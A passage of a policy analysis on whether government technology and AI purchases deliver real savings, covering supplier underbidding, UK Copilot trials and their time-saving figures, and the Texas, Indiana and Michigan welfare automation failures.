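A supplier that bids below cost can also recover the loss by charging for changes. Suppose it expects the call centre system to cost £3.4 million and bids £3 million. If it earns a 40% margin on contract variations, it needs £1 million of them to recover the £400,000. The department negotiates those variations with a supplier that no longer has competitors, and the supplier can plan on them because some change is almost inevitable.

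Even in competitive bidding, firms sometimes raise their bids to cover changes they expect after signature. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that the cost of adapting the work made up 7.5–14% of the winning bid in highway-paving contracts. Paving is a familiar job, though, and a supplier that has never automated a particular benefit may not foresee these costs.

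Buyers sometimes create gaps in the requirements themselves. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) describes commercial teams removing requirements that digital specialists thought essential for running and maintaining a system, and counting the removal as a "saving". If the department later needs the missing feature, it has to buy it through a contract variation.

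### Buying on the supplier's word

A weak bid can be hard for a department to spot because the department usually knows less about the product than the seller does and has to rely on what the seller tells it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much suppliers disclose in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that they fill in voluntarily to describe their systems to public buyers. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American state and local governments.

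The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored the forms on a three-point scale and settled their disagreements by discussion. Suppliers scored best on explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two forms got the lowest mark on training data. More than half (21) gave no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that gave results had tested their system on publicly available data, so a buyer could not easily check or compare the results.

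When asked about performance, some suppliers gave a marketing claim. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", the kind of figure that ends up in a business case. As with the Ministry of Justice's 75% for note-taking, a buyer would need a baseline to convert it into a saving in pounds.

Suppliers gave Kuehnert and colleagues understandable reasons for their silence. Anything they write to a public body may be released under freedom of information law, and competitors could then read it. Many build on another company's model and do not know what went into it. Several also saw the form as a way to attract customers, and some officials were happy with that. One official said they didn't care about the programming and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

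The sample is small and covers only suppliers that chose to take part. A buyer may learn much more in a confidential negotiation or a trial, but that takes people who know what to ask, and the UK government does not have enough of them. It spends at least £14 billion a year on digital technology, according to the National Audit Office. About 6,000 civil servants work in its commercial profession, but only 15 of them manage its relationships with the 19 largest digital suppliers. The auditors found no evidence that anyone at the centre of government had formally assessed what digital buying skills it needs.

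Departments also waste the expertise they have. Several chief digital officers told the auditors that colleagues consulted them only after approving the business case or signing the contract. Business cases sometimes went ahead on simplistic assumptions, without a study of whether the technology could do the job. Commercial directors said that officials concentrate on awarding contracts and pay little attention to managing suppliers afterwards, so a department may learn little from one purchase that helps it judge the next.

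Much of this comes from interviews with digital leaders and suppliers, who have an interest in blaming the commercial teams. The costs are easier to check. Five large programmes that the auditors had examined earlier cost £3.3 billion (26%) more than originally forecast, though inflation accounts for some of the increase and the figures mix price bases.

### Who gains from an optimistic figure

An official who doubts a supplier's figure has little reason to say so. Digital leaders told the National Audit Office that they saw an incentive to show a high return on investment and to give a false impression of certainty. A cautious business case competes for money against less cautious ones, and if it loses, nobody finds out whether its estimate was accurate.

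Ministers also get credit on the day of the announcement, and departments get their funding soon afterwards, but it takes years to find out whether the savings materialise. The five programmes were a combined 29 years late, an average of nearly six years each, which is longer than the five-year maximum for a UK parliament. By then the minister who made the promise has probably moved on, as have many of the officials, and their successors can truthfully say they did not make the forecast.

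Competition for funds may also explain why rail projects exceed their budgets by more than road projects do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found average cost overruns of 45% on rail and 20% on roads. They speculated that road builders, who often receive their money by formula, have less need to make a project look cheap.

### Is optimism the price of getting started?

The economist Albert Hirschman defended underestimating a project's difficulties in *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967). People also underestimate their ability to solve problems, he argued, so they would never begin if they foresaw the difficulties. A "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties until people are committed, and they then solve them, sometimes with benefits that nobody had planned.

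The argument has some appeal for AI, because a department that waited for a reliable estimate might still not have started. By starting early on a false forecast, it might learn how to reorganise its work, and a better model might be released in time to rescue the project.

Hirschman drew his principle from only 11 development projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein, 2016) tested it on a much larger sample and found that happy endings of this kind were rare. More often, planners who underestimated the costs also overestimated the benefits.

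Optimism also affects which projects get started. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish road and rail investments through successive national plans. Most had modest cost increases or none, while a minority became far more expensive. The government had several chances to cancel those projects but rarely did. Eliasson argues that this early commitment does more harm than the overruns themselves. Money stays with projects that looked good because of a poor estimate instead of going to better ones. Early commitment also rewards anyone who understates a cost at the start. Adding a standard allowance to every estimate, based on past projects, would correct the average but would not change which projects are chosen.

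Hirschman's defence is weakest when a project is meant to save money. An irrigation scheme that costs too much may still prove useful in an unexpected way. A department that bought a system to cut its wage bill may also get unexpected benefits, such as shorter queues or better records, but these will not cover salaries if the Treasury has already taken the forecast saving out of its budget.

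## Do the minutes saved in trials turn into money?

A department that distrusts a supplier's forecast can first try the software on some of its own staff. Governments have done this mostly with generative assistants, and evaluators usually report the minutes each user saved per day. The trials ended well before anyone could check whether those minutes led to cashable savings.

### The 26 minutes a day

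The best-known British figure, an average of 26 minutes saved a day, comes from the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) by the Government Digital Service, a central technology unit. Between October and December 2024, 12 public bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Towards the end, the Government Digital Service surveyed the users, and 7,115 replied. They chose a band for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to over an hour. To calculate the average, analysts used the midpoint of each respondent's band and counted the top band as 60 minutes.

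The trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed any work. Users had to imagine how long their day would have taken without Copilot, which few people can do accurately. They also had a reason to overestimate the time saved, because 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

The UK government announced the result as "nearly 2 weeks" a year for each person. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* repeats this figure and describes the saving as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a year of their time back. That calculation applies the survey average to all 20,000 licence holders. But about a fifth of them did not use Copilot in a typical 30-day period, while only 2% of survey respondents were non-users. If that fifth saved nothing, the average drops to about 21 minutes a day and the 1,130 people to roughly 900.

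The announcement linked the trial to the government's £45 billion savings target, but the Government Digital Service said it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved.

### Trials with a comparison group

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. Both groups reported how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for differences in grade, age, job and interest in AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

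The comparison makes this a better study than the cross-government one, but it was not a randomised trial. Licences went to volunteers and to staff whose colleagues nominated them, the department took no measurements beforehand, and every figure is self-reported.

The 19-minute estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. Without it, the estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes. The department says people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so the unadjusted comparison hides part of the benefit. That is possible, but the survey asked about interest in AI after people had used Copilot, and a good experience may have raised it. The analysts did at least choose all their controls before collecting the data, so they did not pick the larger number after seeing both. It still seems reasonable to give 10 to 12 minutes about as much weight as 19.

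The 19 minutes may not be a daily total. The department defined its measure as an average across the eight tasks, and 19 is the mean of its eight estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe for an AI office assistant in 2024. The 19 minutes is therefore not comparable with the cross-government figure of 26 minutes.

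Some of the staff without licences may have been using AI too. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. Comparing licence holders with such colleagues understates what AI can do, but it may be the right comparison for a buyer, who needs to know what a paid licence adds to the tools staff already use.

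The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at individual tasks in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It had 1,000 licences and gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff. Users kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Of these users, 300 agreed to let the department analyse their diaries.

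The analysts then counted as lost any time that users had spent on output they did not use, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and on presentations from 0.8 hours to nothing. Generating images went from a gain of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. This method is right for a savings claim because the department was not paying anyone to do the new tasks before, but it gives no credit for those that may have been worth doing.

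The same department watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. They were only 13 seconds faster at writing emails. They finished slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the people working without Copilot. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although users had reported large time savings for that task in their diaries.

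Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the two groups may have differed in skill. A 2026 model would probably do the spreadsheet task better, but that would not help people estimate more accurately how much time they saved.

Usage data provides another check on the diaries. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would require each action to save about 23 minutes, which is plausible for summarising a long report but not for polishing an email. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though measuring this was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it.

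The Central Bank of Ireland used a stronger design, a randomised trial with 143 staff, about 7% of its workforce. Its researchers registered the design in advance and measured performance on two tasks, one on understanding documents and one on data analysis. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that generative AI could raise performance significantly, but the gain depended on the task. Random allocation removes the worry that enthusiasts chose to take part. However, the trial used set exercises, so the result does not show how much more the bank gets done in a month.

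| Trial | Comparison group | Did anyone measure the work? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | None | No | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 2,535 non-users, not randomised | No | 19 minutes, or 10–12 before adjusting for interest in AI |
| Department for Business and Trade | Five non-users in the timed tasks | Only for 11 people | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |
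| Central Bank of Ireland trial | Yes, randomised | Yes, on two set tasks | Gains that depended on the task |

### Newer and larger claims

In June 2026, NHS England began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, after a trial with 30,000 people in which the reported saving was 43 minutes per person per day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). If all 505,000 saved that much on 220 days a year, the NHS would gain about 80 million hours, the work of some 50,000 full-time employees. A gain of that size should be visible in the number of patients treated or in spending on overtime and agency staff, and those figures would be much better evidence than the 43 minutes reported in the trial.

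Japan's Digital Agency surveyed officials about its generative AI system, Gennai, and estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes a day, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). Almost a third of respondents said they rarely or never used the system. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial with more than 5,765 Copilot licences in 2024, but agencies nominated the participants, so it has the same problem with volunteers and enthusiasts as the British trials.

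Official evaluations also lag well behind the technology. The work and pensions department published its results in January 2026, ten months after its trial ended. The business department's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of an assistant it had built itself, appeared in September 2026, 18 months after the trial finished. Current assistants are far more capable, so the old trials may understate how much time staff could save today, but they are a better guide to what departments do with that time.

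### From hours to pounds

Suppose a department has 10,000 staff, and each saves 26 minutes a day over 220 working days a year. Together they save about 953,000 hours. An employee who costs £40,000 a year and works 1,600 hours costs £25 an hour, so the time saved is worth about £23.8 million. A press office could accurately announce that figure as the value of the time.

Suppose managers turn 20% of the time saved into lower spending, for a cashable saving of £4.8 million. If a licence costs £200 a year, the department pays £2 million for 10,000 of them and is left with £2.8 million before any other costs. That is less than an eighth of the original figure, even if every user reported the 26 minutes correctly.

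The licences cover their cost only if at least 8.4% of the time saved becomes cash savings (£2 million in licence costs divided by £23.8 million in estimated time savings). That threshold rises quickly if the minutes saved are exaggerated.

| Minutes saved a day | Value of the time | Left after licences if 20% is cashable | Share that must be cashable to cover the licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | £39.4 million | £5.9 million | 5.1% |
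| 26 | £23.8 million | £2.8 million | 8.4% |
| 19 | £17.4 million | £1.5 million | 11.5% |
| 11 | £10.1 million | Almost nothing | 19.8% |

The £200 price is a little optimistic. The business news site Verdict put the British list price at £277.20 a year and thought the government could get about 20% off, for a price of about £222. At the full list price, the 26-minute threshold is 11.6%.

Licences for all 10,000 staff cost as much as 50 posts, however many minutes the software saves. Cutting one post in 200 would cover that cost, which is not a demanding target, and a department that can say which 50 posts will go has a respectable case for buying. If it can't, a more precise estimate of the minutes saved will not help much.

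Verdict did a similar calculation for the cross-government trial. It valued the 1,130 years of staff time at roughly £50 million, against about £5.5 million for the licences at list price, a return of around ten to one. It noted that none of the £50 million was cashable.

### Why scattered minutes rarely remove a post

Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, so it takes 17 people to free the equivalent of one post. A team of eight would free about three and a half hours a day, or less than half a post. Even in a team of 17, the manager can abolish a post only if the other 16 can do that person's work. In a claims office, where everyone handles the same kind of case, they probably can. In a policy team, they may not be able to, because the person who leaves may be the only one who understands a subject such as fisheries.

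The saved time also comes in small pieces. Someone who saves four minutes on an email in the morning and six minutes on meeting notes in the afternoon does not have a free half-hour to take over a colleague's cases. Offices that answer the phone need enough people for the busiest hour, so minutes saved on a quiet afternoon do not reduce the number of staff they need.

In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 89% of users who answered a question about the time they saved said they spent it on other work tasks. The department found that users generally moved to other work instead of reducing their workload. Some users at the business department used the time to attend training sessions or take a walk at lunchtime. These are sensible uses of ten spare minutes, but they don't reduce a department's wage bill.

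Hill compares AI in government to electric motors, using an argument from the economic historian Paul David. American factories could buy motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. At first they used a motor to turn the central shaft that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came after managers put a separate motor in each machine and rearranged the factory around them. An AI assistant that helps everyone write the same letters a bit faster resembles the early use of motors.

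Managers can combine scattered minutes into larger savings. They can have one team draft all the letters, so that a 20% saving in time might mean the team needs eight people instead of ten. They can raise the number of cases each person handles. Overtime and agency staff are even easier to cut, because a department pays for them by the hour and can reduce them by a few hours at a time.

They can also leave vacancies unfilled. The 20% in the example equals 119 posts. If 8% of the 10,000 staff leave each year, the department would have to leave about one vacancy in seven unfilled. This avoids redundancies, but the people who leave will not necessarily come from teams with time to spare, so managers would also have to move staff around.

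A department that cuts posts first may never find out whether the software replaced the work. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told Verdict that organisations typically make the cuts and hope technology will handle the work. He thought this could work reasonably well in some services, but that in others the extra capacity would not make up for the missing staff. The budget falls in either case, and an official could credit the whole reduction to AI.

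### Where the gains stop

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or some 13 minutes of a 7.4-hour day. But the chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1%.

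If recorded hours do not fall, employers are still paying for the same amount of work time, which counts against a cashable saving. Workers may still have produced more or better work in those hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover weaker chatbots and employers who had only just begun to adjust.

Gains can also shrink between one stage of work and the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. The 30% increase in releases is substantial, but a forecast based on coding activity would have been far too high.

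*Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reported that more than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British departments and agencies tried AI coding assistants and saved 56 minutes a day each. But a programmer who writes code an hour faster may then wait for a colleague to review it, for a security check or for a decision about what the service should do, so the department can't count on getting its new service sooner or needing fewer people to build it.

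Casework has the same structure. Suppose clerks in an appeals office can draft 100 decision letters a day but lawyers can check only 60, so the office sends out 60. If an AI assistant doubles the clerks' speed, the office still sends out 60. It gains only if it moves some clerks to checking, the lawyers also get faster, or it employs fewer clerks. The first two changes would shorten the queue and the third would cut spending, but all three require a manager to change who does what.

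The loss is larger if faster drafts need more checking. Some staff in the work and pensions trial said that verifying Copilot's output used up the time it had saved, and one thought doing the task by hand from the start would have been better. In the business department's diaries, emails usually took less time to check when Copilot had helped to write them, but presentations took longer to check in 30% of cases. When the person who checks is more senior than the person who drafts, each extra hour of checking costs the department more in salary than an hour saved on drafting.

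### What uncashed time is worth

Advocates of these tools can fairly reply that there are reasons to buy them besides cutting the wage bill. In the worked example, the department pays £2 million for 953,000 hours, or £2.10 an hour, when an hour of staff time normally costs £25. If only a tenth of the reported time is real and goes into useful work, the price rises to £21 an hour, which is still below £25. That is a good purchase for an office that is short of staff, even if no posts are cut.

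A small gain in capacity can make a large difference to a queue. An office that receives 100 cases a day and completes 98 adds two to its backlog daily. If AI lets the same staff complete 5% more, they finish nearly 103 a day, and a backlog of 600 clears in a little over 200 working days. People who had been waiting for months would notice the difference, but the department's spending would not change.

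Better work and happier staff are also benefits. In the work and pensions trial, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale, after adjustment, and the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher. At the business department, neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other users, and one person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". Greater job satisfaction could produce a cashable saving if fewer people resigned and the department spent less on recruiting and training replacements, but the evaluation did not measure resignations.

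These benefits also need evidence, which self-reported minutes cannot provide. To show that AI had shortened a queue, a department would have to record the number of new cases, the number completed per full-time employee and the waiting time, starting several months before it introduced the software. Otherwise, it could credit the software with an improvement caused by a fall in applications. It would also have to count failure demand, such as complaints and repeat applications.

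To check whether AI improves decisions, a department could have experienced staff re-examine a sample of files without knowing which ones involved AI, much as the business department did with its 11 volunteers. This would give an answer sooner than counting decisions overturned on appeal, which takes a long time and misses the many wrong decisions that people never appeal. Asking users is a poor substitute, since the people who made those inaccurate slides might well have been pleased with them.

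Managers are also useful sources because they see whether work arrives sooner and how much of it they have to send back. They can be enthusiastic about the tool too, but they aren't estimating their own speed. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* collected data from both participants and their managers.

The department would also need a fair comparison, which it could get cheaply by giving the software to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest six months later. Comparing whole teams is better than comparing individuals because it shows whether a gain in drafting is lost at later stages of the work. A 6% difference is hard to detect, however. If output normally varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10%, the department would need about 45 teams with the software and 45 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it.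 That is too many teams for a single office, but feasible for a government handing out 20,000 licences.

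## What happened when US states bought systems to replace caseworkers?

Texas, Indiana and Michigan bought systems that they expected to do most of a caseworker's job, rather than save each employee a few minutes a day as an office assistant does. Caseworkers interview people applying for public benefits, check their papers and decide, or help to decide, what they should get. The systems consisted of call centres, scanned documents and software that applied fixed rules, and included nothing like a 2026 language model. Even so, Texas planned to cut thousands of posts, and Indiana planned to move most of its caseworkers to contractors.

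### Texas

Until 2005, Texas state employees in local offices decided who qualified for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2003 the legislature told the Health and Human Services Commission, which ran the offices, to set up call centres if they would be cheaper. The commission's business case of March 2004 estimated that they would save $388.8 million over five years. The commission then decided to use a contractor, added several other services to the deal and raised its estimate to $646 million. In June 2005 it signed a five-year, $899 million contract with a group of firms led by Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing company.

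That price excluded postage, printing and the maintenance of hardware and software, which the commission took out of the contract during negotiations and agreed to pay for itself, at about $95 million. Two smaller additions brought the total to just over $1 billion.

Most of the saving depended on cutting staff and closing offices. Under the business case, 217 of 381 offices would close and about 4,500 of some 7,300 jobs would go by May 2006. The commission later scaled this back to 99 closures and about 2,900 job cuts but kept the $646 million target. In July 2006 its head told legislators that it would reach the target by counting savings on benefits as well as on administration. Lower benefit spending is an efficiency only if the people who lose the money were not entitled to it.

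The call centres relied on TIERS, an eligibility system that the state had been developing since 1997 and had used in only four offices. Accenture had about six months to take it over, adapt it to the new way of working and set up call centres with hundreds of staff. The company finished testing three days before the pilot opened in the Austin area on 20 January 2006.

Under the contract, no more than 5% of callers were supposed to give up before anyone helped them, but almost 12% did in February and 22.6% in April. Callers waited an average of more than 11 minutes in March, against a limit of two. Federal food stamp officials listened to 20 recorded calls and found that operators often gave wrong or confusing information. The commission paused the rest of the rollout in April, and in May it sent most of the pilot's cases back to local offices.

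By then those offices were short of staff. In autumn 2005, about three months before the pilot began, the commission had told thousands of employees they would lose their jobs within a year, and many left early. It now postponed the layoffs, kept about 1,000 posts it had planned to cut, hired some 1,050 temporary workers and paid other employees bonuses to stay.

The legislature had already taken the expected saving out of the budget, cutting $65.1 million of state money from the programme for 2006 and 2007. The commission then had to find an extra $99.9 million, so the project cost $34.8 million more than had been budgeted before the cut.

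A state financial review of October 2006 blamed the commission as much as Accenture. The official who led it was running for governor at the time, so its figures deserve more trust than its wording. The reviewers objected that the contract paid for each step of an application, including $2.38 for every document that arrived. In their worked examples, Accenture earned $20.24 from an application that went smoothly, but $27.50 if it lost the form twice and then asked for more papers. The contract therefore paid the supplier for failure demand, the extra work created by its own errors. An extra $7 or so gave Accenture little reason to lose forms on purpose, and the commission said it would recover payments for errors through audits, but by July 2006 it had recovered nothing.

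Policy changes caused some of the harm. Between December 2005 and August 2006, the number of children in the state's health insurance scheme fell by 27,567, or 8.5%. Families complained of lost forms and wrong decisions, but the commission had also made 27 major changes to the scheme, including new requirements for proof of income and assets. Some children would have lost their cover even if the software had worked perfectly. Nobody can say how many, because the commission did not track complaints and appeals well enough.

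In *Government Reform Hearing* (2006), its slides for legislators, the commission said in its defence that it had tried the system in only 4 of more than 300 offices, that the faults lay in areas that were the supplier's responsibility, and that the supplier accepted that it had to improve. It also said that no savings could begin until the rollout was complete. These are reasonable points, since a pilot exists to find faults before they spread. But the layoff notices went out across the state, not just to the pilot offices.

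Accenture also had a defence, because it had inherited TIERS, had little time, and had rated the risk of system failure as critical four weeks before the launch. The commission's inspector general found that the eligibility process running on TIERS was not properly designed or not working effectively, according to Government Technology's *Texas HHSC Inspector General Finds Faults With State's TIERS and IEES*.

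By the end of August 2006, Texas had paid Accenture more than $123 million and had spent $279 million on TIERS since development began. It cancelled the five-year contract in March 2007, less than two years in.

### Indiana

Indiana had modelled its plan on Texas's. When Texas cancelled, Indiana's caseworkers were just then moving to a contractor, as the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch* (2007) reported.

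Governor Mitch Daniels wanted to replace what he called "America's worst welfare system". In *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (2006), his office promised a saving of nearly $500 million over ten years. A group led by IBM would charge $1.16 billion and the state would spend another $500 million, compared with $2.1 billion to modernise without a contractor.

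The choice of baseline made the projected saving from Indiana's welfare contract with IBM look larger. State officials put the saving at $490.8 million compared with an upgrade run by the state, but at $341.6 million compared with keeping the existing system, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Plan pays contractors $1.16 billion to IBM to upgrade state's welfare process* (2006). Governor Mitch Daniels quoted the larger figure, which included $149 million from avoiding the extra cost of an upgrade that Indiana had not yet bought.

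Under Indiana's plan with IBM, nobody was supposed to lose their job. About a third of the staff who handled eligibility would stay with the state and make the final decisions, and the rest would move to IBM's partners on equal or better pay. IBM and its partners also promised to create 1,000 new jobs in the state. Moving caseworkers off the state's payroll would save on their wages only later, if the contractors needed fewer of them.

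Applicants would no longer have to see a caseworker. They could apply online or by phone, and staff in central offices would process the cases task by task. About 1,500 state employees transferred from March 2007, according to the state Court of Appeals ruling in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Vaidik, 2014). A pilot began in 12 counties that October, and both sides immediately saw unanswered calls and late applications. The state still approved another 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more in May, bringing the total to 59 of 92.

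The state also kept adding to the work. Vaidik records that eleven expansions, made through contract variations (change orders in the US), added $178 million to the price. The total rose 15%, from $1.16 billion to about $1.34 billion. One expansion added a new health insurance plan for uninsured residents, which attracted far more applications than the state had forecast, and IBM fell further behind. The $178 million equals just over half of the saving against the old system, but not all of it is an overrun, because the original baseline did not include the extra work.

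The contract gave the state little leverage during the rollout. Many of the performance standards applied only once all 92 counties were on the new system, which never happened. The two sides agreed to start applying 11 of these standards in September 2008, but the penalties for missing such standards ranged from $500 to $5,000.

By mid-2009 the share of mishandled claims had risen to 18.2%, from 4.38% before the contract, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract*. Federal officials wrote to the state about long waits, wrongful removals from the rolls and denials without proper notice of the right to appeal. Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009. According to Washington Technology's *Indiana fires IBM from $1.3 billion welfare contract* (2009), he said the state was "still on track to save taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars" but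 that the service had not improved. Even if the state did save that money, it would not count as an achieved saving under the British Treasury's test, which requires performance to be no worse.

The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010.

| Year | Court | Decision | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Trial court | IBM's breach was not serious enough ("material") to justify cancelling for cause | State owes IBM $62.7 million, including interest |
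| 2014 | Court of Appeals | The breach was material | IBM keeps $49.5 million in fees; state's damages still to be set |
| 2016 | Supreme Court | The breach was material, for different reasons | As in 2014 |
| 2017 | Trial court, new judge | State's damages are $128 million | IBM owes $78.2 million after its fees |
| 2018 | Court of Appeals | Damages upheld | IBM also gets interest on its fees from 2012 |
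| 2019 | Supreme Court | Damages upheld, 2012 interest refused | IBM owes $78.2 million |

IBM argued that events had overwhelmed the system. The recession began to affect Indiana two months after the pilot started, and the state's unemployment rate more than doubled over the next two years. When floods hit in 2008, the state moved about a third of its own and IBM's workforce to emergency applications. IBM also argued that the real problem was the state's decision to move away from face-to-face meetings.

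The first judge, David Dreyer, called the affair "a perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012). He accepted that IBM had performed poorly in some respects, but found that the state had benefited from the contract, including through "significant" administrative savings. He said the project had given Indiana "a new welfare system that works better", according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana can’t collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules*. Daniels replied that the improvement came after IBM left, and that the backlog had since fallen by 81%, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic* reported.

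The Indiana Supreme Court rejected IBM's excuses based on the terms of the contract. Justice David (2016), in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, wrote that the contract was based on the assumption that Indiana would have no serious economic downturn, but IBM could request changes if this proved wrong and never did. IBM also had to notify the state if a flood stopped it from doing its work, and it gave no notice. The state had already paid IBM extra for the health plan's applicants. The benefits to the state were irrelevant because the test under the contract was IBM's performance, which IBM's own executives had admitted was unsatisfactory.

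IBM's defence is better as an explanation than as a legal excuse. The old offices would also have struggled with a doubling of unemployment. But demand for welfare rises in every recession, so a ten-year welfare contract that assumed no serious downturn was relying on luck. The head of the state's welfare agency also told IBM in an email that its call centre's performance was "perhaps the worst" he had ever seen. Vaidik dates the email to June 2007. If the date is right, the complaint came before the recession, the floods and even the pilot, when the main change so far had been the transfer of staff.

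After cancelling the contract, Indiana ran a "hybrid" system that kept IBM's infrastructure and most of its subcontractors but moved decisions back to local offices and restored face-to-face contact. According to IBM, the state also went back to handling applications case by case rather than task by task. This suggests that the way the state and IBM had organised the staff did more damage than the software, though the recession also eased over the same period.

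The hybrid system needed more people and more office space. According to Riley in *Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp. v. State*, its extra costs made up most of the $128 million in damages, but the courts refused to add the salaries of newly hired state employees. Indiana had paid IBM $437 million, so its net payment after the final award was about $359 million. Early in the case, it had also agreed to pay one law firm up to $8.05 million, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Connected law firm's deal with Indiana grows*. In October 2019, ten years after the cancellation, the Supreme Court was still settling the date from which interest ran (David, 2019, *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State*).

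The litigation determined who had broken the contract and what they owed, but not whether Indiana saved money compared with either of its baselines.

### Michigan

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether recipients had committed fraud. Michigan is a weaker test of a savings forecast than Texas or Indiana, because its clearest figures are about errors. But MiDAS could still save staff time. Bridge Michigan reported that it was "designed to operate without human oversight", so the agency could accuse someone of fraud without paying staff to review the file.

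Falsely accused people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The following April the state's auditor general reported that the agency still needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them.

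A review that became public in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer-made fraud findings it covered were wrong, Associated Press (2017) reported. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called the use of a fully automated system "completely reckless" and a violation of federal law, and demanded a review of every case, according to Michigan Public (2016).

The agency then worked through about 28,000 more cases dating from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have been involved in more of these cases, which would explain the lower error rate. If so, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but almost half the findings were still wrong, and the agency's rules for what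 counted as fraud must have caused some of the errors, along with the software.

Software can find discrepancies by comparing records, but a discrepancy alone doesn't show whether somebody lied or made a mistake. A list of suspects that is 93% wrong would waste a lot of an investigator's time, but the harm came from the agency treating everyone on the list as guilty.

Checking the claims by hand would have cost much less than the errors did. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. If an employee had spent two hours on each of their files, at an assumed cost of $50 an hour, the agency would have paid $4 million. In 2022 the state paid $20 million to settle a class-action lawsuit over the false findings, which is only $500 for each of the 40,000. It also had to refund people who had repaid money they did not owe, and to pay staff to re-examine the old cases.

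The agency has since awarded Deloitte, which had worked on TIERS in Texas, a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. Not all of that is a cost of the failure, since a system from 2013 would eventually need replacing anyway.

The agency could say in its defence that it had confirmed 52.5% of the later cases, so much of the fraud was real. State auditors also criticised it for removing fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, which supports the case for having some kind of checks.

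### Common causes and differences

Officials in all three states took people off the work before they knew whether the system could do it alone, and then paid people to do it again. Texas brought in temporary staff, Indiana expanded its local offices, and Michigan assigned employees to check the computer's findings. Returning work to people can cost more than leaving it with them, because experienced staff may have left and those who remain can ask for a bonus to stay.

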